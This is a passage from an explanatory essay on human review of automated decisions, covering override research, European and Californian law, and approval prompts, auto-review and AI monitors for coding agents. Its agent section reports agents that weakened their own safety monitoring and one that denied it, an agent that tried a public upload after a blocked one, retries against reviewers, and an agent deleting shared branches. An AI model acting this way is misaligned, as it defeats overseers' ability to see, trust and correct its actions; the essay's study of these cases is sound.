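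For a time, the program's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about the families, so the tool displayed some scores that were too high or too low, though most were close to the correct value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the worker did. Nobody could ethically have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant showing staff false scores about real children.

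Workers sent for investigation 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were more willing to go against the tool when it was wrong, even though doing so required approval. The difference is modest, though, and more than half of the wrongly labelled calls still led to an investigation.

The result was clearer for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent on almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families took on more than half of the underrated cases, compared with 15% of the others.

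After the tool arrived, the share of the highest-risk calls that hotline staff sent on rose from 58% to 71%, so they were paying it some attention, not just happening to agree with the correct score from their own reading of the files. The correct score is still only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker could trust it and still have a good reason to decide otherwise, such as what the caller had just said or a recent investigation of the same family.

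They think two conditions helped. Workers could still open the county's records, which were right even when the tool had misread them, and they had learned the job before there was a score. Staff who have only worked with the tool may be less able to notice when it is wrong, and Recht warns that people who defer to formulas for too long lose their expertise. If an employer limits discretion because its staff add little, they may become even less able to contribute over the years.

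Yet the workers don't seem to have discovered the fault. They corrected for it call by call while the tool kept showing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found the fault if the tool had shown the values it was using, although they might also have trusted those values and stopped checking the records.

### Who should override, and in which cases?

If overrides do poorly on average, there is good reason to doubt that everyone should override freely, but an employer still has to decide who may override and when. If the bail courts had banned overrides, they would have reduced misconduct overall but lost the contribution of their six or so best judges. They could instead have given more freedom to judges with a good record, but that would be hard to do fairly, because measuring a judge's record takes many cases and a method as elaborate as the one Angelova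 and colleagues used.

Making overrides more difficult, for example by requiring a supervisor's approval, is a cruder filter. It raises c in the override threshold, which discourages overrides when the reviewer is unsure. This improves decisions if confident reviewers are usually right. But an overconfident reviewer will put the chance that the system is wrong near 100% and override it anyway, while a more modest colleague with better evidence gives up.

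Limiting discretion is safer when the system predicts exactly what the decision should depend on and the reviewer has no additional facts. Bail decisions in that city came close to meeting the first condition, but child protection decisions don't. Loan officers did better when they had learned something about a borrower that wasn't available to the AI. An employer could allow overrides only when the reviewer names a fact missing from the system's data, then check how often each kind of fact led to a better decision. This would apply Meehl's test to broken-leg exceptions while still allowing them.

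### Improving accuracy and catching breakdowns

Most of these averages come from systems that were working roughly as intended. A reviewer who makes decisions slightly worse while the system works can still be worth having for when it breaks.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers who override freely raise that to 120. For ten weeks of the year, a fault makes 500 decisions a week wrong, and free overriding brings that down to 300. Suppose also that reviewers who can stop the system would do so after one week of the fault, and that engineers would then repair it at once.

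| What reviewers can do | Wrong decisions in the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,200 |
| Override individual decisions | 8,040 |
| Stop the system | 5,600 |
| Both | 6,420 |

In a year without a fault, letting reviewers override freely would add 1,040 wrong decisions, and researchers studying that year would be right to conclude that the reviewers made things worse. In the year with the fault, reviewers are worth having even if they can only override, but they are worth much more if they can stop the system. The best arrangement in this example lets them stop the system but not override individual decisions. This holds only if they notice the fault quickly. If they took eight weeks instead of one, stopping the system would leave 8,400 wrong decisions, and overriding case by case would be better.

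The two jobs therefore require different freedoms. Someone whose job is to improve accuracy must be able to change individual decisions, though an employer can reasonably limit that power to the people and cases for which it has been shown to help. Someone whose job is to catch breakdowns needs access to the original records, enough cases to see a pattern, and the authority to stop the system or reach a person who can. Since faults are rare, many of these reviewers' alarms will be false, and if their employer punishes them for false alarms, they will soon stop raising alarms at all. They also need a different method of checking from the system's, which Michigan's fraud investigators lacked when they used the same averaging as MiDAS.

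Banning overrides can make a tool's failures harder to catch, because a sudden rise in overrides may be the first sign that it has broken down. An employer can keep that signal by letting reviewers record disagreements without changing the decision. The employer could also use the record to assess reviewers' judgement, at least where it can see what happened after the decision, as when the tool releases someone whom a judge would have jailed.

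## What must a human reviewer be able to do for the review to count?

Most legal tests of human review depend on whether the reviewer may change the decision. Few deal with how much time the reviewer has, or with what happens to a reviewer who changes too many decisions.

A hypothetical physician, Ruth, checks a program that recommends how many weeks of home care each patient should get. She has the right training and the authority to change any recommendation. Her employer allows her four minutes per case, although reading a whole file takes twelve, and she reviews 100 cases a day. She also has an adherence target, under which she may change at most 1% of recommendations. (naviHealth's target worked differently, by limiting total days.) If ten of the day's recommendations are wrong, Ruth must let at least nine of them through to meet her target.

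The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it when appropriate, and intentions that fit the job. Ruth has a way to intervene, and we can assume she means well. But the time limit leaves her without the information she needs to judge the output, and the target takes away her freedom to override it. Whether her review would still count in law depends on where she works.

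### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, another law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

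If "solely" is read literally, Ruth's employer could escape the rule by having her click once. Green warns in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such wording encourages organisations to add a superficial reviewer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Humanwashing* (2026) about the phrase "human in the loop", which can make a system sound safe while taking its decisions outside the GDPR's protection.

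Data protection authorities have tried to close this gap. In 2018 guidance, the EU's authorities said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Green, both they and the UK's ICO expect reviewers to weigh a recommendation alongside all other relevant information. They also warn that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. A regulator who read Ruth's job description would probably approve of her role as a reviewing doctor, but in practice she accepts 99% of recommendations and doesn't have time to read the files.

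In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA argued that any decision was the bank's, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the woman would have had little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could say it had made no decision.

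Ruth's target would be strong evidence under this test, since her employer has put in writing that she is to follow the program 99% of the time. But the case concerned a score passed from one company to another, and the court set no percentage for "draws strongly". Her employer could also argue that the program is right 99% of the time, and nobody could check that claim without re-examining some cases.

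National judges have also examined what reviewers do in practice. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act.

Even if Ruth's review didn't count, her employer might be able to rely on one of the exceptions. A patient could then ask for human intervention, but Article 22 doesn't expressly stop the employer from giving the case to a colleague with the same target. If the colleague's review were also a token one, the same objection would apply, but the patient would have to know enough to raise it.

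### The UK makes "meaningful" the legal test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the idea of meaningful review from guidance into UK statute. Under rules in effect since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and does not mention performance targets, so Ruth's position would be much the same as under the GDPR.

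The Act also made it easier to decide without a reviewer. An organisation may now generally make significant decisions automatically if it informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so Ruth's employer still has a reason to claim that her review is meaningful. A lender that uses no sensitive data has less reason to pretend that a person decided. This may reduce the number of token reviewers, but by allowing more decisions with no reviewer.

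### The EU AI Act separates the builder from the employer

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed list of what a reviewer must be able to do. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

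These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the listed uses include employment and credit assessment, and the original date was August 2026. Legislators postponed it partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late.

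The provider of Ruth's program could comply with much of Article 14 by supplying clear instructions, an override button and a way to stop the program. The provider doesn't set her caseload or her target. Her employer, which the Act calls the "deployer", has a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Ruth could plausibly argue that four minutes is too little support and that she lacks authority if using it puts her job at risk, but Article 26 mentions neither time nor targets.

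The duty concerning automation bias would help Ruth less. She may know that the program is wrong and approve its output anyway because of the target. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning notice should not be enough, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But they also explain that it would be hard to prove bias had influenced a decision, because a single case rarely shows it and re-creating the reviewer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. An expert could check time stamps for signs of inattention. In Ruth's case, a claimant could also use the written target, without having to prove what Ruth was thinking.

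### California's rules and a limit on penalties

Since January 2025, California has required health insurers under its supervision to have a licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical issue, make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. If the insurer uses AI, the tool may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients.

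If Ruth refused care without considering the patient's history, the insurer could not defend itself by saying that she had the authority to approve it. The rule therefore limits time quotas indirectly, because an insurer that allows four minutes for a file that needs twelve makes compliance very difficult. The insurer could reply that many files are short or that a doctor needs only part of the history. The law would probably not have protected most of naviHealth's patients, even in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

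California's privacy regulator has a second set of rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care, although much medical information is exempt. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Otherwise, the business must tell people about the system, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

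An older federal rule for employer health plans comes closer to covering Ruth's target. Plans may not hire, pay, promote or dismiss claims reviewers based on how likely they are to support a denial of benefits. Ruth's employer could argue that it rewards agreement with the program, not denials, since it would also penalise her for cutting too many weeks of care. That argument would be weak if the program usually recommended less care than patients' doctors requested.

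| Rule | Power to change the decision | Four minutes a case | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and UK 2025 Act | Needed for meaningful review | Evidence that review isn't meaningful | Evidence that review isn't meaningful |
| AI Act Article 14 (from December 2027) | Provider must build it in | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI Act Article 26 (from December 2027) | Employer must grant it | Perhaps too little "support" | Perhaps too little "authority" |
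| California medical reviews | Professional must make the decision | Unlawful if it prevents the required review | Not mentioned |
| California automated decisions (from January 2027) | Required | May prevent the required analysis | Perhaps a limit on authority |
| US employer health plans | Not the subject of this rule | Not mentioned | Unlawful if it rewards denials |

### Does a reviewer excuse a bad system?

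Green thinks it is a mistake to rely on human oversight of government algorithms. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the subject. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised the reviewer's discretion and seven called for "meaningful" involvement, which none of them defined precisely. He argues that people are generally poor at telling which outputs are wrong, so they can't provide the protection policymakers expect. Agencies can still point to the reviewer when critics ask whether they should be using the system at all.

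Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores when sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any has no purpose. He argues that if the court doubted COMPAS's accuracy, it should have kept the tool out of court until it improved.

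More recent evidence supports part of his case. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

Human oversight can also shift blame for an automated system's failure onto a person who had little control over it. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

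Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, who had followed a poor procedure but had not chosen the technology. By the chief's account, the technology misidentified people 96% of the time.

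In a less clear-cut case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised the driver, and also Uber's arrangements for keeping drivers attentive. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was seriously at fault, not merely a scapegoat, but punishing her did nothing to correct Uber's part in the crash.

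Fear of becoming a scapegoat should in theory make Ruth more willing to override, because it raises her penalty for accepting an error (A in the override threshold). But any one case is unlikely to cause a public scandal, and her employer checks the target every month, so she may reasonably fear missing the target more. If one of the nine errors harms a patient, the record will still show that she approved it.

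Green would make the agency justify the system before using it. Officials would first decide whether the use is acceptable, how much individual judgement the decision needs and whether the algorithm is reliable enough. They would then test the system with the people who will oversee it, starting with laboratory experiments, and publish the results. An elected body or a public consultation would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council approves it. If Ruth's employer were a public agency, Green's proposal would require it to show that physicians with four minutes a case catch enough errors to make their review worthwhile.

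This seems right as an answer to organisations that use reviewers as an excuse. But an institution that approves a system in advance can't know the facts of later cases. In Michigan, the agency reversed some fraud findings because it had reached the claimant and learned something new. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County had access to records that their tool had misread, and Green acknowledges that they caught many of its errors. A person who wants to challenge a decision also needs somebody who can hear them and change the result, and a general report on the system's accuracy can't replace that.

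Institutions also make mistakes. The Polish parliament passed the law on profiling, and the highest Dutch court for childcare benefit cases accepted the all-or-nothing recovery rule for years. An institution can learn from corrections in individual cases that it approved something harmful. Green also rejects simply removing reviewers, so the disagreement is mostly about how far their presence should justify using an automated system.

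Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their framework, some people correct individual outputs, others look for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. They judge the arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn against making someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Ruth's corrections could be useful in such an arrangement, but because of the target, the people who could fix the program would not see most of the errors.

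### Equal reasons for accepting and rejecting

If reviewers must explain only their disagreements, overriding the system takes more work than agreeing with it. An employer can remove this difference by requiring the same explanation for every decision. The Chinese small-business lender does this, and its loan officers often departed from the AI. But the company never compared this rule with one that requires explanations only for overrides, so the rule's effect is untested. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures that still need evaluation.

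If Ruth had to explain acceptances as well as rejections, and each explanation took one minute, she would spend 100 of her 400 minutes writing and have only three minutes left for each case. Her employer could instead ask for reasons in a random 10% of cases, chosen before she answers. She would then write for about ten minutes a day and face the same chance of paperwork whether she accepted or rejected. But most overrides would come without an explanation, so engineers would learn less about the program's faults.

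Reviewers may also borrow the program's reasons, as most of Herdağdelen and colleagues' participants did. An employer could check for this by asking reviewers to cite a fact from the file that the program's explanation does not mention, although a straightforward case may not contain one.

### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who sees the program's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. To prevent this, an employer can hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The EDPS says some hospitals encourage radiologists to work this way with AI. Green cites experiments in which people working with algorithms got better results when they made a preliminary decision first. This remedy therefore has better experimental support than equal paperwork.

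The record would also show how much the target affects Ruth. Suppose her first judgement differs from the program's in 12 cases out of 100, but her final decision differs in only one. She has abandoned 11 disagreements. In some of them, the program may have shown her something she had missed, so the number alone doesn't prove she gave in to pressure. An independent doctor could examine the 11 cases to find out how often her first judgement was right.

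This method takes longer than glancing at a recommendation, and four minutes may not be enough for an independent judgement. Reviewers who want to avoid awkward records might guess what the program will recommend. The method also doesn't suit systems such as IPIC that select the cases, because a caseworker who opens a file already knows that the program has recommended action.

A second reviewer can serve a similar purpose. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and migration authorities from this requirement where it would be disproportionate. The EDPS distinguishes between a second person checking the first one's decision and both deciding without seeing each other's answers. Reviewers who decide separately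 are less likely to follow each other, but two reviewers with Ruth's target would both have reason to follow the program.

### Planting errors

Airports regularly test whether their X-ray operators are paying attention. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fake weapons or other threats to images of real luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells the operator whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests using similar checks for automated decisions. Yin and colleagues' proposal, described earlier, would also pay reviewers for correcting planted errors.

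If Ruth's employer planted 50 errors and she found 40, her detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A low rate would show that she was missing errors, but not why. A reviewer who rejected everything would find all 50, so the employer must also measure how often she changes correct recommendations. It must prevent planted refusals from reaching real patients. It must also exclude planted cases from her adherence target, or correcting the errors would make her miss it.

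Planted errors can make review look better than it is if they are easier to catch than the program's own mistakes. Suppose Ruth reviews a program's decisions, and half of her cases are easy and half are hard. The program is wrong in 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones. Ruth misses 10% of the errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. If her employer tests her by planting errors equally in both kinds, she will miss 30% of them, but she misses 46% of the program's own errors.

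Multiplying 10% by 30% gives an estimate that 3% of all cases will contain an error Ruth misses. The real figure is 4.6% (half of 2% × 10%, plus half of 18% × 50%). It is higher because the program makes most of its mistakes in the cases Ruth also finds hardest. She misses 46% of its real errors, about one and a half times her rate for planted ones.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes this ratio as a measure of independence. He writes about AI models that write and check software, but applies the idea to people as well. A ratio of 1 means that the checker misses the system's own errors no more often than other errors. A higher ratio can mean that the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system, as Michigan's investigators did when they used the program's averaging method, or that the planted errors were too obvious. Airports routinely use planted threats, but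 Ghanem's measure is still only a proposal for human oversight, and finding a reviewer's miss rate on real errors requires somebody else to re-examine the cases.

### Comparing overrides with errors

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish police tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool was wrong.

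Suppose a system gives one of two possible answers. Let e be the share of its outputs that are wrong and v the share that reviewers override. An override corrects the output if it was wrong and creates an error if it was right. If e and v are both small, the share of wrong decisions after review is between |e − v| and e + v. It is lowest when as many overrides as possible fall on wrong outputs, and highest when they all fall on correct ones.

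With e at 10% and v at 1%, at least 9% of Ruth's cases will still be wrong, however good her judgement is, so her target is incompatible with correcting most errors. If both rates were 5%, the final share of errors could be anything from 0% to 10%, depending on which cases she overrode. An override rate that matches the error rate therefore doesn't prove that the review is good, and a regulator who simply demanded more overrides could make decisions worse.

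The employer can estimate e by having experts re-examine a random sample of outputs, ideally with a different method and without seeing the program's answer. It can also compare what reviewers do with correct and incorrect outputs, as researchers did in Allegheny County. Unlike the two overall rates, this comparison shows whether reviewers override the right cases.

Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The selection is unfair by the provider's own measure, but the employer may still judge it fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use a different test. In such cases, an audit can show how often reviewers disagree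 with a particular standard, but not which standard is right.

### Protecting the caseload

A lower caseload gives reviewers time to find information that the program missed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops had no comparison group with more time, so we can't tell how much a lighter caseload would have improved the grading.

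The laboratory experiments on time pressure described earlier found only small effects, and none tested a protected caseload in a welfare office or an insurance company. This gap is surprising, given how often staff complain about time. An employer could fill it by randomly assigning reviewers to different caseloads and having independent experts check a sample of their decisions.

Giving Ruth the full twelve minutes for each file would be expensive. She would finish about 33 a day, and her employer would need three doctors to do the work she now does alone. It could instead let her examine a third of the cases properly and leave the rest to the program. The EDPS warns that people outside such a sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, and that checking decisions only after they take effect may be too late to prevent harm. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the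 system's output is uncertain. A sample would still protect patients better than 100 reviews in which the doctor can't read the file, as long as anyone left out could ask for a proper review.

More time would not help Ruth much if her target stayed the same. She might find all ten errors in a day's cases and still be allowed to correct only one. Removing the target while keeping the four-minute limit would let her correct every error she found, but she would find fewer than she would with more time.

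### The power to stop the system

Reviewers who keep finding the same fault need a way to stop it at the source. Article 14 will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but this will be of little help if managers forbid reviewers to use it.

In 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades. The algorithm lowered about 40% of the grades teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The government abandoned the adjusted grades only after a public outcry.

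Giving every reviewer the power to stop a whole system would create other risks. Ruth might mistake a run of unusual cases for a fault, and halting the program could delay care for thousands of people. Her employer could let any reviewer pause a single case, and let several reviewers who report the same problem pause all similar cases until an engineer has looked at them. Reviewers should be able to see one another's reports, because a fault that affects one case in a hundred may look like an isolated mistake to each of them. The employer would also need a fallback, such as continuing existing care, so that a pause doesn't harm patients.

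No study described here compares reviewers who can stop a system with reviewers who can't, so the case for this remedy rests on reasoning and past failures. An employer could at least test the procedure with a drill. It could introduce a fault into a copy of the system that affects no real patients, then record how long reviewers take to notice it, whether they feel able to report it, and how long managers take to act.

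## Do people who oversee AI agents face the same imbalance?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as running code or sending messages. Some agents show the user an *approval prompt* and wait for a person to allow or refuse the next action. That person often has more formal authority than the Home Office's caseworkers or naviHealth's case managers. They can refuse without giving a reason, type a new instruction or end the session. But the agent decides how to interpret the instruction, what plan to follow and which tools to use, while the prompt covers only a single step.

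Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user asking Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The agent had decided what "old" meant and where to look before it issued the command. A prompt at that point would have asked the user to allow or refuse a deletion. The user could have refused with a click, but would have had to work out the agent's earlier choices to know whether to do so. Of the four ways to restrict a reviewer, limited time and information therefore matter more here than narrow criteria and penalties.

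### Two hundred prompts a day

Developers have to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day when responding to approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A developer who got 200 prompts a day and spent ten seconds on each would spend about 33 minutes reviewing them. Ten seconds is enough to recognise a routine command, such as one that runs the program's tests.

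Suppose one of the 200 prompts is for a script that would alter the database customers are using. To understand it, the developer has to read the script, confirm which database it will change and check that there is a recent backup. If that takes 15 minutes, this one prompt needs as much time as 90 ordinary ones. A developer who still wanted to finish in 33 minutes would have about five and a half seconds for each of the other 199.

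The developer can easily find an extra quarter of an hour to examine a risky command, but it is hard to know which of the 200 prompts needs it. If it takes a minute to tell whether a command is risky, sorting all 200 takes three hours and twenty minutes, and the developer still has to examine the risky one.

The ten-second limit follows from the number of prompts and the developer's wish to get work done, even if no manager sets it. An employer could make it worse by judging developers on output. Anthropic reports that among business customers, people using its automatic approval system complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project) than others. They may have been more productive to begin with, but a manager who expected the same output from everyone would give staff a reason not to read prompts.

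### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

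Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more of their input. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because people had enough help and wanted to carry on alone.

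Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer, because few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

When Claude Code asked for approval, users granted it 93% of the time in an earlier Anthropic count and 97% of the time by August 2026. In June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

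OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Its agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with the word "python". Since a Python program can do nearly anything, such a rule removes most of the protection.

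### Is it sensible to approve nearly everything?

It could be. Most agent actions are harmless, and many of the others can be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions taken by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Suppose two of the developer's 200 prompts are harmful. At a 97% approval rate, the developer refuses six, which could include both. The approval rate can't show whether the harmful prompts were among those refused, just as the 0.58% override rate couldn't show whether Poland's profiles were right.

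Claude Code users approve plans much less readily than later prompts, rejecting 39% of them when the agent sets out what it intends to do and asks for approval. A plan shows choices that a later prompt doesn't, so people may be using their judgement when they can see the choices. But a plan can also be unsuitable without being dangerous, and it is easy to change early. Even someone who read every prompt carefully would therefore probably reject plans more often than prompts.

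An experiment provides more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. They then gave the same commands to auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer. The published totals imply the following split.

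| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. The two tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped only six more.

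Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who got through that many prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, a developer who got 200 prompts in one session would see three quarters of them after the fiftieth.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone protecting their own company's database might check more carefully. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked. In a separate test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, an earlier version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

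Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but a gap of 800 commands to six is too large for these caveats to explain. Approving nearly everything works for most prompts but fails on the rare dangerous one, which is the reason for having prompts.

### Where agents differ from systems that decide cases

If a person ignores an approval prompt, the agent waits, so doing nothing amounts to refusal, much as an IPIC recommendation that nobody opens leads to no enforcement. This default favours caution more than Cigna's batches of prepared denials did. But the approver's own work stops while the agent waits, and this delay is part of the effort of disagreeing, which the override threshold includes. Trębacz and colleagues complain that an agent can't halt every few minutes for permission to fetch a web page.

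A developer also suffers more from a bad approval than a welfare official does. If the agent deletes the developer's work, the developer has to redo it. That should encourage care, but it does less to protect people outside the conversation, such as colleagues who share the server or customers whose records the agent can read.

Agents act in sequences, so steps that each look reasonable can add up to something harmful. Inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. Publishing code there is routine, but this upload was dangerous because of what the report contained and where it had been meant to go. Someone who approved each command separately might not have made the connection, whereas a Polish counsellor had the whole profile on one screen.

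An agent can also try again. If a reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions and an agent makes three different attempts at the same thing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, but persistence still helps the agent. To limit retries, Anthropic hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. naviHealth's repeated denials had a similar effect, although a person had to start each new review.

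People seem to supervise agents less when the work is more complex. In Anthropic's February study, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' simplest actions on its public API, but only 67% of actions for the most complex goals. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a difficult task may get less human attention per action than an easy one.

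### When the agent can affect what the overseer sees

nH Predict could produce a bad forecast, but it couldn't edit the case manager's notes or switch off the audit. Agents with access to a company's computers sometimes can. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then denied doing so, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, an overseer can't respond to an alert that never arrives.

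An agent's explanations can also mislead the person reviewing its work. Most practitioners in the causal inference study described earlier repeated an AI agent's arguments when they explained their choices. Anthropic designed auto mode with this risk in mind. Its reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. A person asked to approve a command has probably read those explanations already.

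Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A person who relies on a monitor's alerts therefore has to consider how much the monitor can detect as well as whether they have time to respond.

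### Do the people who train models have less discretion too?

Human judgement also shapes the agent before anyone uses it. In a common training method, people called annotators or raters compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model* to predict which answers raters prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

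*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the raters' room for judgement "alignment discretion". Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One principle favours listing the possible illnesses accurately, another favours sending the person to a doctor, and a third favours not alarming them. Each is reasonable, but the rater has to pick one answer, and the choice doesn't record which principle the rater put first or why.

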